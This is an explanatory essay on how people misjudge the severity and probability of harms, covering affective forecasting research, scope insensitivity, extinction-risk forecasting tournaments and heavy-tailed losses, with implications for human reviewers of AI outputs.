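To judge how bad a harm would be, people often try to imagine how it would feel. Someone checking a chatbot's medical advice might picture living with the chronic pain that a patient could suffer by following wrong advice. Psychologists use the term "affective forecast" for a prediction of how one will feel after an event. Most evaluations have no right answer to check against, but researchers can compare an affective forecast with what people report afterwards.

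According to Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), people predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad, but they make more mistakes about how strong the feeling will be and how long it will last.

### Why people expect to feel worse than they do

The best-known mistake is the impact bias, the tendency to expect an event to affect one's feelings more strongly or for longer than it does. Researchers have found it in people predicting how they would feel after a break-up, a lost election or a failed bid for tenure. *Using emotion to guide decisions* (Carlson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) gives the two usual explanations. The first is that people focus on the central event and forget everything else that will occupy them. Someone looking forward to a holiday pictures the sunset over the beach but not the sunburn and wet clothes. Football fans made less extreme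 predictions about how they would feel after a defeat when they had first listed what else they would be doing that week.

The second explanation is that people overlook how quickly they adapt. Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues named this "immune neglect" in 1998, by analogy with the body's defences. People who lose a job, for example, find reasons why it was not right for them, but they do not foresee doing this.

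Experience does not seem to correct the mistake. *Time heals all wounds?* (Crawford and Marsh, 2023) describes research on people who failed a driving test. They expected their disappointment to fade steadily, but it faded much faster, and those who had failed before predicted no better than those who had not. This seems to count against the view that practice with feedback makes intuition reliable, since people soon find out how they feel. They may not improve because they rarely write down what they expect to feel, so they never notice that they were wrong.

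Adaptation can even make the worse of two harms wear off sooner. In *The Peculiar Longevity of Things Not So Bad*, Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues (2004) asked people how long they would dislike someone who had hurt them. Participants predicted that they would dislike a person who hurt them a lot for longer than one who hurt them a little, but the opposite happened. Gilbert and his colleagues suggest that only intense distress sets off the processes that relieve it. Similarly, a commuter who walks trips of up to a mile and cycles longer ones can reach a more distant place sooner. At 3 miles an hour on foot and 12 by bicycle, a one-mile trip takes 20 minutes and a two-mile trip takes 10.

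The commuter's example also shows the limits of the effect. A ten-mile trip takes 50 minutes by bicycle, so a long enough ride still takes longer than a short walk. People surely do not recover from torture sooner than from an insult, and an experiment on hurt feelings doesn't test whether they do. Some harms are also hard to adapt to. The Happier Lives Institute argues that people give too little weight to chronic pain and mental illness because sufferers adapt to them poorly and others find them hard to imagine.

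If people always overlooked adaptation, and adaptation were strongest after the worst events, they would overestimate harm more as its severity increased. A reviewer who made this error would block some harmless outputs but would rarely let a terrible one through.

### How much of the bias comes from the question

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* that researchers had exaggerated the impact bias by asking people one question and scoring them on another. In a typical study, people imagine that an event has happened and predict how happy they will feel "in general". Some time after the real event, researchers ask them how happy they are feeling in general, without mentioning the event. Participants may take the first question to be about the event and the second about their whole lives.

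To test this, Levine and colleagues surveyed 394 students before and after the 2008 US presidential election. Supporters of John McCain predicted they would feel very little happiness if Barack Obama won. Those who later answered the general question were much happier than they had predicted, by 1.44 standard deviations. Those who were asked how happy they felt about Obama's election gave answers that differed from their predictions by only 0.05 standard deviations. In a separate survey, three-quarters of the students who got the general question said they had taken it to mean how they would feel when the result came to mind.

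In another experiment, clearer wording reduced the bias but did not remove it. Students predicted how happy they would be "in general" after an exam, on a scale from 1 to 9. Those who got a lower grade than they expected had predicted an average of 4.42 but reported 6.36. A second group first answered two extra questions, which made it clear that "in general" meant their overall mood. Their predictions were too low by 0.63 points, compared with 1.94 in the first group, so the wording accounted for about two-thirds of the error.

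Levine and colleagues also combined the results of 84 earlier studies. People overestimated their feelings by 0.80 standard deviations when researchers asked a general question after a delay. The figure was 0.37 when researchers asked about the event itself after a delay, and −0.01 when they asked about it immediately.

Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, who had done much of the original research, replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out many contrary studies, classified studies badly, miscoded some results and pooled conditions that were meant to have opposite effects. By their calculations, the 0.37 should have been 0.53 and the −0.01 should have been 0.50. Levine, Lench and colleagues rejected most of these changes in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013). They added that general questions after a delay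 still gave the largest bias with either set of figures, which was what they had set out to show.

Levine and colleagues also ran a new experiment with a more distressing event. One group read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading all of it. Their average prediction was 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Other people read the whole article and rated how they felt. The average was 4.33 for those who rated their feelings immediately, 3.41 for those who first answered two questions about things such as the quality of the writing, and 2.93 for those who first watched a neutral two-minute video. The researchers count the predictions as accurate when compared with the immediate ratings, because the difference was not statistically significant. But with about 90 people in each group, they could easily have missed a modest bias.

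The impact bias seems real but considerably smaller when people know which feeling they are predicting. Carlson and colleagues found the same pattern among 178 medical students waiting to learn where they would train. The students predicted how intense their happiness would be better than how often they would feel it or how long it would last.

The dispute also shows that "how bad would it feel?" can have two correct answers. Levine and colleagues describe a study in which people recorded their moods in electronic diaries before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A few months later, their everyday moods were no different from before, but they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger when researchers asked about the attacks. Judged by everyday mood alone, the attacks would seem to have done these people almost no harm.

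### When people underestimate

People sometimes make the opposite mistake, such as underestimating how much a sad story or a mildly sexist remark will hurt. Buechel, Morewedge and Zhang (2016), in *Impact bias or underestimation?*, propose that the same process produces both errors. A real experience takes up most of a person's attention, which leaves little for details such as how large a prize is or how likely they were to win it. Someone who only imagines the experience has attention to spare and gives these details more weight than they will have when it happens.

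Whether people overestimate or underestimate a feeling depends on how large the outcome is, how surprising it is, and how distant it is in time. People expect large outcomes to feel more intense than small ones, and surprising outcomes more intense than expected ones, and they exaggerate both differences. They also exaggerate how much distance in time dulls a feeling. The 2017 version of *Impact bias or underestimation?* reports experiments in which people overestimated how good it would feel to win a large prize they did not expect, and underestimated the pleasure of a small prize they did expect. They also overestimated how bad a long unpleasant video about a near event would make them feel, and underestimated the effect of a short one about a distant event.

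A disaster caused by AI might be enormous, improbable and decades away. On this theory, its size and improbability should lead people to overestimate how bad it would feel, while its remoteness should lead them to underestimate it. Improbability matters here only because people expect surprises to affect them more, which is separate from whether they judge the probability correctly. Buechel and colleagues predict that conflicting cues will partly cancel out, but they give no weights, so the theory can't be used to predict whether people would overestimate or underestimate overall.

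Improbability may also matter less for the worst outcomes. In six earlier experiments, Buechel, Zhang and colleagues (2014) found that people who imagined an outcome paid too much attention to its probability, but less so when the outcome was more intense. If this holds for disasters, the remaining influences are size, which raises predictions, and distance, which lowers them. However, the experiments involved prizes and videos, so applying their results to disasters is a large extrapolation.

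### Whether predictions get worse for more serious events

To test whether error grows with severity, we can look at events that are barely unpleasant. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) analysed two weeks of diaries from 69 Stanford alumni and college students. Each morning, participants named the thing they were least looking forward to that day and predicted how it would make them feel. In the evening they reported how it had gone. On a scale from 1 to 5, they overestimated their negative feelings by 0.16 points and underestimated their positive feelings by 0.15. They were also good at predicting when they would feel worse than usual.

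Moeck and colleagues call these errors small, which is true relative to the full scale. But the events were so mild that the average negative feeling was only 1.71, or 0.71 points above the bottom of the scale. Measured from the bottom, the predictions were more than a fifth too high. The same calculation for the article about a child's death gives an error of 18%, if that scale also started at 1. Two studies with different methods provide only weak evidence, but the proportional error was not clearly larger for the sadder event.

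The diaries are a weaker test of Buechel's theory than they may seem. Moeck and colleagues expected people to overestimate their negative feelings partly because the events were near and probable, but on Buechel and colleagues' account, high probability should have lowered people's predictions.

Moeck and colleagues also found that accuracy depended on when they measured the feelings. In another study, 209 people predicted each evening how they would feel the next day. They overestimated their negative feelings by 5.7 points out of 100 compared with ratings at random moments during the day, but not at all compared with how they remembered the day that evening. For predictions about the week ahead, the errors were 16 points compared with the momentary ratings and 8 compared with memory. Predictions seem to get worse over a longer horizon, at least by these measures.

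Christophe and Hansenne (2021), in *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting*, tested importance more directly. They asked 295 people in a Belgian hospital lobby to choose an event about four weeks away, such as dinner with a mother-in-law or telling relatives about a bad diagnosis. Participants rated the event's importance and predicted how they would feel shortly afterwards, from 1 (extremely bad) to 10 (extremely good). On average, they felt half a point better than they had predicted. The error was larger for bad events than for good ones, but was unrelated to importance.

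Christophe and Hansenne mention a few earlier studies, on subjects such as football and romance, that did find larger errors when people cared more about the outcome. Their own study included only events that were almost certain to happen as planned, so it left out the nasty surprises that people might find hardest to predict.

Still, studies more often find that people overestimate how bad they will feel. Patel and Urry (2024), in *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, list 21 recent results on negative feelings. People expected to feel worse than they did in 16 of them, and better than they did in two. Most of the events were things like elections, exams and races, so these results are weak evidence about agony.

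### Judging pain while comfortable

Some evidence suggests that people underestimate severe pain. In *What Constitutes Torture?* (2011), Loran Nordgren, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and George Loewenstein asked people to judge interrogation methods such as solitary confinement, sleep deprivation and exposure to cold. Some participants answered while experiencing a very mild version of the method, such as being tired or having an arm in ice water. They were more likely than comfortable participants to call the method torture or unethical.

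Nordgren and colleagues call this an empathy gap, in which people in one physical or emotional state misjudge what another state is like. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), the researchers best known for the impact bias, also accept that calm people can underestimate how strongly they will react when they are not calm. So even they do not think that people always overestimate their reactions.

The experiments cannot compare anyone's judgement with the experience of torture, because nobody was tortured. Nordgren and colleagues think the comfortable participants were wrong, which is plausible because people with an arm in ice water are at least feeling some extreme cold. In principle, though, the comfortable participants might have been right and those with cold arms might have exaggerated. Even if Nordgren and colleagues are right, the size of the mistake is unknown, since people with an arm in ice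 water may also have underestimated what it is like to spend a night in a freezing cell.

Whoever was right, the judgements depended on something irrelevant to the case. Nearly everyone who reviews AI outputs is physically comfortable while doing so, so the effect would be a shared bias, which averaging their ratings would not remove. If some reviewers were comfortable and others in pain, the effect would instead add noise to the ratings.

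Nordgren's results are compatible with the impact bias. Most studies of the impact bias ask how people feel some time after a disappointment, when they have had a chance to adapt, whereas torture and burns involve immediate physical pain. The same reviewer might therefore overestimate how bad it is to lose a job and underestimate how bad it is to be burned, and so judge the two harms to be closer in severity than they are.

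### Rating the worst health states

Health economists have the most experience of asking the public to put numbers on severe suffering. They need to know, for example, whether a health service should pay for a treatment that relieves extreme pain or one that helps people walk. In a British survey that Paul Dolan analysed in *Modeling Valuations for EuroQol Health States* (1997), about 3,000 people valued health states ranging from slight problems to being confined to bed, unable to wash or dress, in extreme pain and extremely anxious or depressed.

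The survey used a method called the time trade-off. Participants imagined living in a state for 10 years and said how many years of full health would be just as good. Someone who answered 6 years gave the state a value of 0.6, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. For a state they thought worse than death, they instead imagined some years in that state followed by *x* years of full health, 10 years in all, and said what *x* would make this no better or worse than dying immediately. The formula for these states was

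value = −*x* / (10 − *x*)

People's answers in such surveys usually differ more for severe states than for mild ones. The formula causes some of this spread, so the spread alone doesn't show that judgement gets noisier as suffering gets worse. If someone changes their answer from 6 years to 6.25 for a mild state, its value rises from 0.6 to 0.625. If they change *x* from 9.5 years to 9.75 for a terrible one, its value falls from −19 to −39. Analysts knew about this problem and compressed the negative values so that none was below −1, a convenient limit that participants had not chosen.

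Values for mild states also have less room to vary, because nobody can rate a state above 1. Some of the disagreement about severe states is genuine and need not involve a mistake. People differ in whether they think life in extreme pain is worse than death, and their religion or their own illnesses may affect their answer.

More disagreement between people is therefore not good evidence that each person is less reliable. To show that individuals judge severe states less reliably, researchers would need to ask the same people to rate the same mild and severe states twice, several weeks apart, and find that their ratings changed more for the severe ones on a scale that did not exaggerate the differences. This would measure only consistency, because someone who has never been in extreme pain could give the same wrong answer twice.

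### When more people are affected

The evidence about large numbers is more consistent. In 1992 William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, a second 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88, so the average offer was 10% higher for a hundred times as many birds.

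This has become the standard example of scope insensitivity. Daniel Kahneman's explanation is that people imagine a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and decide what to pay based on how that image makes them feel. The image is the same whether there are 2,000 birds or 200,000.

Critics have found several problems with the study. Hardly anyone could pay $8,000 to save birds, so we should not expect offers to rise a hundredfold, though most people who can afford $80 could have offered $160. The economist Michael Hanemann pointed out in 1994 that the survey also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of their population. Someone who cared about the species' survival rather than individual birds would have had good reason to treat these alike. Each participant also saw only one of the three numbers, and people respond more to size when they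 can compare two cases.

People are not always this insensitive. Richard Carson reviewed similar surveys in 1997 and found that most of them detected higher offers for larger benefits. This is evidence against the idea that people ignore numbers altogether. But a large enough survey would detect even a 10% increase in offers, so these results don't show whether people respond to numbers enough to judge catastrophes reliably.

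### Lives saved

*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and two colleagues, 1997) avoided some of these problems by asking about human lives and other people's money. Participants imagined working for a foundation and decided how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease put 15,000 people at risk, and 100,000 when it put 290,000 at risk. The foundation would thus pay about $1,111 per life saved in the first case and $100 in the second.

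Participants would have asked for 9,000 both times if they had cared only about the number of lives saved, and would have gone from 9,000 to 174,000 if they had cared only about the proportion. Their answers fall between the two. A foundation that wanted to save as many people as possible would not reject a project that saved 50,000 and fund one that saved 9,000. Some participants, though, may have reasoned that a bigger problem offers easier gains, so an institute working on it ought to achieve more.

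In another experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, people were more willing to send aid that would save 4,500 refugees when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. They call this psychophysical numbing, a name that comes from research on the senses, which respond more to relative changes than to absolute ones. A candle brightens a dark room noticeably but hardly changes a bright one. Similarly, 4,500 lives seem to matter less against a background of many more deaths.

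Numbing could arise because people think in proportions, or because large numbers fail to move them emotionally. The emotional explanation lost some support when Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated a well-known experiment with about a thousand people. The original found that people give more to help one identified victim than to help victims described by statistics, but the replication found no such difference. This does not affect the results of the grant or refugee experiments, in which nobody was identified, but it is a reason not to assume that weak feelings explain those experiments' findings.

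### What a logarithm does to a million deaths

Some surveys suggest that people's valuations rise roughly with the logarithm of the number affected, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Suppose a reviewer scores disasters this way, using logarithms to base 10:

| Deaths | Score | Score per 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 0.006 |

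A thousandfold increase in deaths only doubles the score. If every death counts equally, the reviewer undervalues each death in the largest disaster by a factor of 500 compared with the smallest.

On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 deaths to 10,000 would quadruple the score, from 1 to 4. Going from a million deaths to a billion, also a thousandfold increase, would raise it by only half, from 6 to 9. So a logarithmic response gets less sensitive as disasters get larger, as the view that judgement is worst at the extremes predicts.

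This matters most when the reviewer also has to consider probability. Suppose one policy will certainly cause 1,000 deaths and another has a 1% chance of causing a million. The second causes 10,000 deaths on average, ten times as many as the first. But if the reviewer scores the two harms 3 and 6 and multiplies each score by its probability, the first policy gets 3 and the second gets 0.06. The reviewer will then strongly prefer the second policy, even though the arithmetic is correct.

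A rating scale with a fixed top can erase the difference between very large harms. If a disaster with 1,000 deaths scores 10 out of 10, one with a million deaths must score the same. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord similarly argues that because we regard any nuclear war as an utter disaster, we fail to distinguish one that would kill millions from one that would kill a thousand times as many and perhaps end humanity's future.

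These findings are compatible with those of Buechel and colleagues, who found that people are too sensitive to size, because the standard of accuracy differs. Buechel and colleagues compared people's predictions of their feelings with what they later felt, and those feelings respond only weakly to size. Someone might correctly predict that news of a million deaths will upset them hardly more than news of a thousand, but their feelings would still be a terrible measure of the harm.

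### Where error grows with severity

Judgements about the number of people harmed are therefore the best evidence for the view that extremity itself causes error. If each life matters equally, people undervalue additional lives, and the shortfall is greatest for the largest disasters. We should be less confident about exactly how the shortfall grows, because most experiments compare only two or three numbers and few come close to a million deaths.

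There is no comparable trend for the intensity of one person's suffering. People tend to overestimate the effects of disappointments and may underestimate severe pain, but the studies use different scales and cover different moments. Christophe and Hansenne's results suggest that errors in ordinary life don't necessarily grow as events become more important. People disagree more about the worst health states, but that could reflect their values and how the survey scores are calculated.

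A better study of intensity would follow patients through procedures ranging from blood tests to dressing changes for severe burns. Beforehand, the patients and outside reviewers would predict how bad the pain would be at its worst and how much it would affect the patient's mood over the next month. The patients would later answer the same two questions about what they experienced. The reviewers would judge every case twice, some weeks apart, so that researchers could separate bias from noise. If severity makes people unreliable, the reviewers' errors should grow steadily from the blood tests to the burns, even as a percentage of the pain patients report. The study could not include torture, but it would cover much worse experiences than a disappointing exam.

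For numbers, researchers could ask people how much public money a government should spend to prevent disasters that kill between 10 and 10 million people, with the same information about each victim. They could then fit the answers to a simple curve:

value = constant × (number of deaths)^*k*

If *k* is 1, twice as many deaths are worth twice as much money, but if it is 0.5, it takes four times as many deaths to double the sum. The researchers should estimate *k* separately for small, medium and very large disasters. If *k* is low but constant, people underreact to a tenfold difference in deaths as much when comparing small accidents as when comparing catastrophes. If *k* falls as the death toll rises, people get worse at comparing disasters as the differences between them grow.

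## Judging very small probabilities

To compare possible disasters, people have to judge how likely each one is and how bad it would be. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) estimated the chances of global disasters. It also surveyed the public. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion beneath it, the median estimates among 912 college graduates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

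The researchers then went back to the same people with a list of reference events, which are events of known probability used for comparison. For example, a tossed coin has a 1 in 2 chance of landing tails, a person has a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and a random newborn has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming US president. This time respondents had to fill in the X in "a 1 in X chance". Their median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

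The figure for AI was now 600,000 times smaller. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. A government that would treat a 2% risk from AI as an emergency could reasonably spend its money elsewhere if it believed the risk was 1 in 30 million.

### Which answer to believe

Both versions of the question probably influenced the answers. People asked for a percentage tend to pick a number between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may say 2% without meaning 1 in 50. Ezra Karger, who helped run the survey, gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. He said she called herself an optimist about AI and then put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

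Showing people a list of very unlikely events has the opposite effect. When the researchers removed the lowest reference events, several respondents chose the lowest number left. Karger thought these people might be badly calibrated, or might just mean that the risk was very low. If they meant only that, multiplying their number by 8 billion would be a mistake.

The survey therefore shows that the estimates are unstable, but not which is closer to the truth, and nobody has a record of similar cases to check them against. The lower figures are not obviously better. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about 1 in a million over the next century, which makes 1 in 15 million look too low for extinction from all causes combined. But 2% could still be far too high for AI. The researchers also changed the reference events and the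 answer format at the same time, so we don't know how much each affected the estimates.

AI's share of the total risk changed little between the surveys. It was 40% in the first and 50% in the second, if we divide the median estimate for AI by the median for total risk. People may be more consistent when they compare dangers than when they put a number on each, as the raters in *DisaBench* were.

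Karger said in September 2024 that his team had not yet tried this on superforecasters or experts. Their estimates would probably move less than the public's, because many had already settled on a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Still, the effect on the public was so large that a much weaker one would matter. An effect half as strong on a logarithmic scale would divide an estimate by about 775, turning 3% into roughly 1 in 26,000.

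### How far forecasters disagree

The tournament brought together 169 people between June and October 2022. They made forecasts in private, then argued about them in teams online, with cash prizes for the most persuasive explanations. These were their median estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by three dates:

| Extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
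|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.07 | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 8 |

The two groups' estimates for 2030 were the closest when measured in percentage points, but the furthest apart as a ratio. The ratio is the better measure for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because an estimate 200 times higher justifies spending 200 times as much. The choice of measure also affects how much the debate appears to have brought the groups together. Before the debate, superforecasters put the risk by 2100 at 0.5% and AI experts put it at 6%. Afterwards, the gap in percentage points had halved, but the experts' estimate was still eight times higher, compared with 12 times at the start.

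Individual answers differed far more than these medians suggest. Among 88 superforecasters, leaving aside those who answered zero, the highest probability of extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. The 29 AI experts agreed more closely, though the answers of all but two still ranged almost a thousandfold, from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. For extinction by 2030, the experts' answers differed by a factor of around 10 billion.

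Some of this variation is probably meaningless. No one has evidence that could distinguish a 1 in a billion chance of extinction from a 1 in a trillion chance, and people who give either answer may just mean "no". But a disagreement between 0.38% and 1 in a million has practical consequences, and superforecasters were on both sides of it.

People's estimates seem to differ by larger ratios as the probabilities get smaller. We'd expect this if people judged small probabilities worse, but there are other explanations. Large probabilities can't differ by as large a ratio, because none can exceed 100%. People can also agree about a danger but disagree about when it will come. In Karger's 22-person project, the sceptics put the risk by 2100 at 0.1% and the other camp put it at 25%. When he asked about a broader set of AI disasters over the next 1,000 years, the sceptics said 30% and the other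 camp said 40%. The sceptics' estimate for this century was so low mostly because they believed the danger would come later.

The tournament's experts also cannot be treated as typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which pays unusual attention to extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Perhaps the experts who stayed were the ones who already took such risks seriously.

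### Risks people read about and risks they live with

Parents who look up a childhood vaccine may read that it causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. Their doctor knows the same statistic but has given the vaccine to hundreds of children, probably without seeing it cause a seizure. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) suggested that parents and doctors may disagree about vaccination partly because they learned about the risk in different ways.

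One experiment tested how 100 students in Haifa chose between gambles for small sums, using six problems. Half of the students read the odds. The others saw two buttons on a screen and could click each as often as they liked to sample its outcomes before choosing one to play for real money. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32, which loses slightly more on average. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of the students who read the odds, but only 28% of those who clicked the buttons. Another problem offered a 2.5% chance of winning 32 points or a 25% chance of winning 3. The 2.5% chance was slightly better on average, and 64% of the students who read the odds chose it, compared with 12% of those who clicked the buttons.

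Psychologists call the first pattern overweighting a rare event, and the second underweighting it. These terms refer to how people choose, not to the probabilities they would state. The students who read about a 10% chance of a large loss knew it was 10%, but chose as though it were higher.

Much of the underweighting came from small samples. The students typically clicked 15 times, about seven times on each button. In a problem where one button gave 32 points 10% of the time, 18 of 25 students never saw that outcome. Even people who see some rare events tend to see too few. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a 10% gamble, 392 of them will see the event fewer than the expected two times and 323 will see it more than twice.

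This imbalance becomes much larger for rarer events. Suppose 1 in 10,000 commands destroys something valuable, and ten reviewers each follow up 1,000 commands. On average, about nine will see no disaster. The tenth will see one and may conclude that the chance is 1 in 1,000, which is ten times too high. Their experience is about right on average, but nine of the ten have learned that disasters never happen, without making any mistake in reasoning.

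Later research supports this explanation but finds it incomplete. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig's *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the difference between the two kinds of decision. The difference remained when people's samples matched the true odds almost perfectly, although its size depended on the kind of gamble. Some of the difference may be sensible. Klingebiel and Zhu point out that someone who reads a probability knows it exactly, whereas someone with a few draws has only an estimate. They found that people's choices respond to how much confidence a sample justifies.

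Telling people the odds may not help for long. In experiments with repeated choices, people who had read the odds initially preferred a certain loss of 1 to a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. After seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, they switched to the gamble. Similarly, developers who are warned about destructive commands could come to see the warning as less relevant with each harmless approval.

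A regulator who reads about a danger could therefore overestimate its probability, while a developer who approves commands all day could underestimate the same danger. That would fit the first public survey, whose respondents may never have thought about extinction until a question described it. But the experiments counted any event with a probability of up to 20% as rare, and the rarest had a 2.5% chance. They are therefore much better evidence about why reviewers overlook occasional accidents than about how people judge a one-in-a-million catastrophe.

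### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By 2025, researchers could check the forecasts for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. One was about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given this result a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

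Both groups also underestimated how well language models would do on three standard tests. Over all four AI questions, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. But both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024. The median expert predicted 0.60 million tonnes a year and the median superforecaster predicted 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

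Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than the public. The median forecast was more accurate than a typical member's, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rule of predicting no change.

The rule did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events, most of which did not happen. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 events a 5% chance and exactly one occurs, as the forecast implies. Their average Brier score is 0.0475, where lower is better. Someone who gives each event a 0% chance scores 0.05, which is almost as good. If none of the events occurs, the second person gets a perfect score. A rule like this can do well on most questions about disasters and still be useless for deciding which disasters to prepare for.

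The olympiad result alone is weak evidence that superforecasters are badly calibrated about unlikely events, because events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. All four AI results together would be much stronger evidence if they were unrelated, since the superforecasters' own probabilities would then imply only about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so the superforecasters may have made a single mistake that affected every forecast. If the speed of improvement alone determined the results, the chance of all four could have been as high as 2.3%.

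Experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on AI tests in an exercise that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). On tests such as MATH, the results fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions", meaning they were much better than the forecasters had thought likely. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated but superforecasters had not.

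Together, these results are good evidence of a shared bias about the speed of AI progress, but they reveal little about whether people can tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance, since most of the questions were not about anything so unlikely.

A mistake about what is typical has a larger proportional effect on the estimated probabilities of unlikely outcomes. Suppose AI progress over some period follows a bell curve, and a forecaster centres the curve one standard deviation too low. They will give a 50% chance to a result that really has an 84% chance, too low by a factor of 1.7. They will give a 2.3% chance to a result that really has a 16% chance, too low by a factor of seven. A result they consider a one-in-a-million chance will really have a chance of about 1 in 11,000, almost 90 times higher. The effect is weaker when the distribution has a heavy tail, but the example shows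 that judgement can get worse in the tail even if people have no special difficulty with small probabilities.

The most accurate forecasters did not agree about the long-term risks, so we cannot rely on them for an answer. The Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of risk by 2100. Participants who were best at predicting what the others would say gave lower estimates of every risk, but predicting opinions is a different skill from estimating the risk of extinction accurately.

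Another problem with forecasts of disaster is that people may act on them. *Improving judgments of existential risk* remarks that it would be "poor form" to celebrate predicting a train wreck that someone could have averted. If a warning leads people to prevent the wreck, the forecast will look wrong, and an ordinary accuracy score will penalise the person who gave the warning.

### How likely and how large

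Even a perfectly calibrated probability may leave out what matters most, the size of the loss. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, has made this criticism of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research first identified superforecasters. Forecasters in a tournament typically estimate the probability that something will happen, such as a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2020) objects that we bear the whole loss, which could be $1.1 billion or $100 billion.

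Let *K* be the threshold and *P*(*x*) the chance of a loss greater than *x*. The expected loss from events beyond the threshold is

*K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x*

where the integral runs from *K* upwards. The first term counts each of these events as if it cost exactly *K*. The second adds the amount by which they exceed it. If losses follow a bell curve, the second term becomes negligible compared with the first as the threshold rises. Very large losses are then only slightly larger than the threshold.

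Many disasters seem to follow something closer to a Pareto distribution, a standard example of a heavy tail. Beyond the threshold, the chance of a loss greater than *x* is *P*(*K*) × (*K*/*x*)^*a*, where a smaller exponent *a* means a heavier tail. The integral then comes to *K* × *P*(*K*) / (*a* − 1). Adding the first term and dividing by *P*(*K*) gives

average loss beyond the threshold = *K* × *a* / (*a* − 1)

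If *a* is 1.5, the average is 3 times the threshold, and if *a* is 1.1, it is 11 times the threshold. Two reviewers could agree that an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a loss of more than $1 billion, but one might use an exponent of 1.5 and the other 1.1. The first would calculate an expected loss of $300,000 and the second $1.1 million, so only the second would pay $500,000 for a safeguard that removed the risk. Someone who just multiplied the probability by the threshold would get $100,000.

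The reviewers' beliefs differ less than this suggests. A loss of more than $2 billion is 2.8 times less likely than one of more than $1 billion if *a* is 1.5, and 2.1 times less likely if *a* is 1.1. Experience would rarely settle which reviewer is right. Even with ten losses beyond the threshold on record, an estimate of *a* near 1.3 would have a standard error of about 0.4, as large as the difference between the reviewers' values, and no one has a record of ten $1 billion losses caused by AI agents making the same kind of mistake.

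If *a* is 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite average. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, say that the exponent for pandemics is well below 1, and that the same applies to wars. A pandemic can't kill more people than are alive, so the true average is finite, but it depends heavily on the few worst cases. For example, if *a* is 0.5 and the death toll is capped at 8 billion, the average for disasters that kill at least 10 million people would be about 560 million.

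Probability and expected loss can move in opposite directions. Yudkowsky describes dams and levees that made floods less frequent while average yearly damage rose. A correct forecast of fewer floods could have misled a homeowner deciding whether to buy insurance.

Taleb also thinks psychologists have been too quick to accuse people of overestimating rare dangers. When people estimate how common tornadoes or botulism are, they may let the severity of the harm influence their answer. That would be a mistake about probability but could still lead to a sensible decision. The gambles Hertwig and colleagues used cannot settle this, because each had a fixed prize or loss, and the losses from most real disasters are not fixed.

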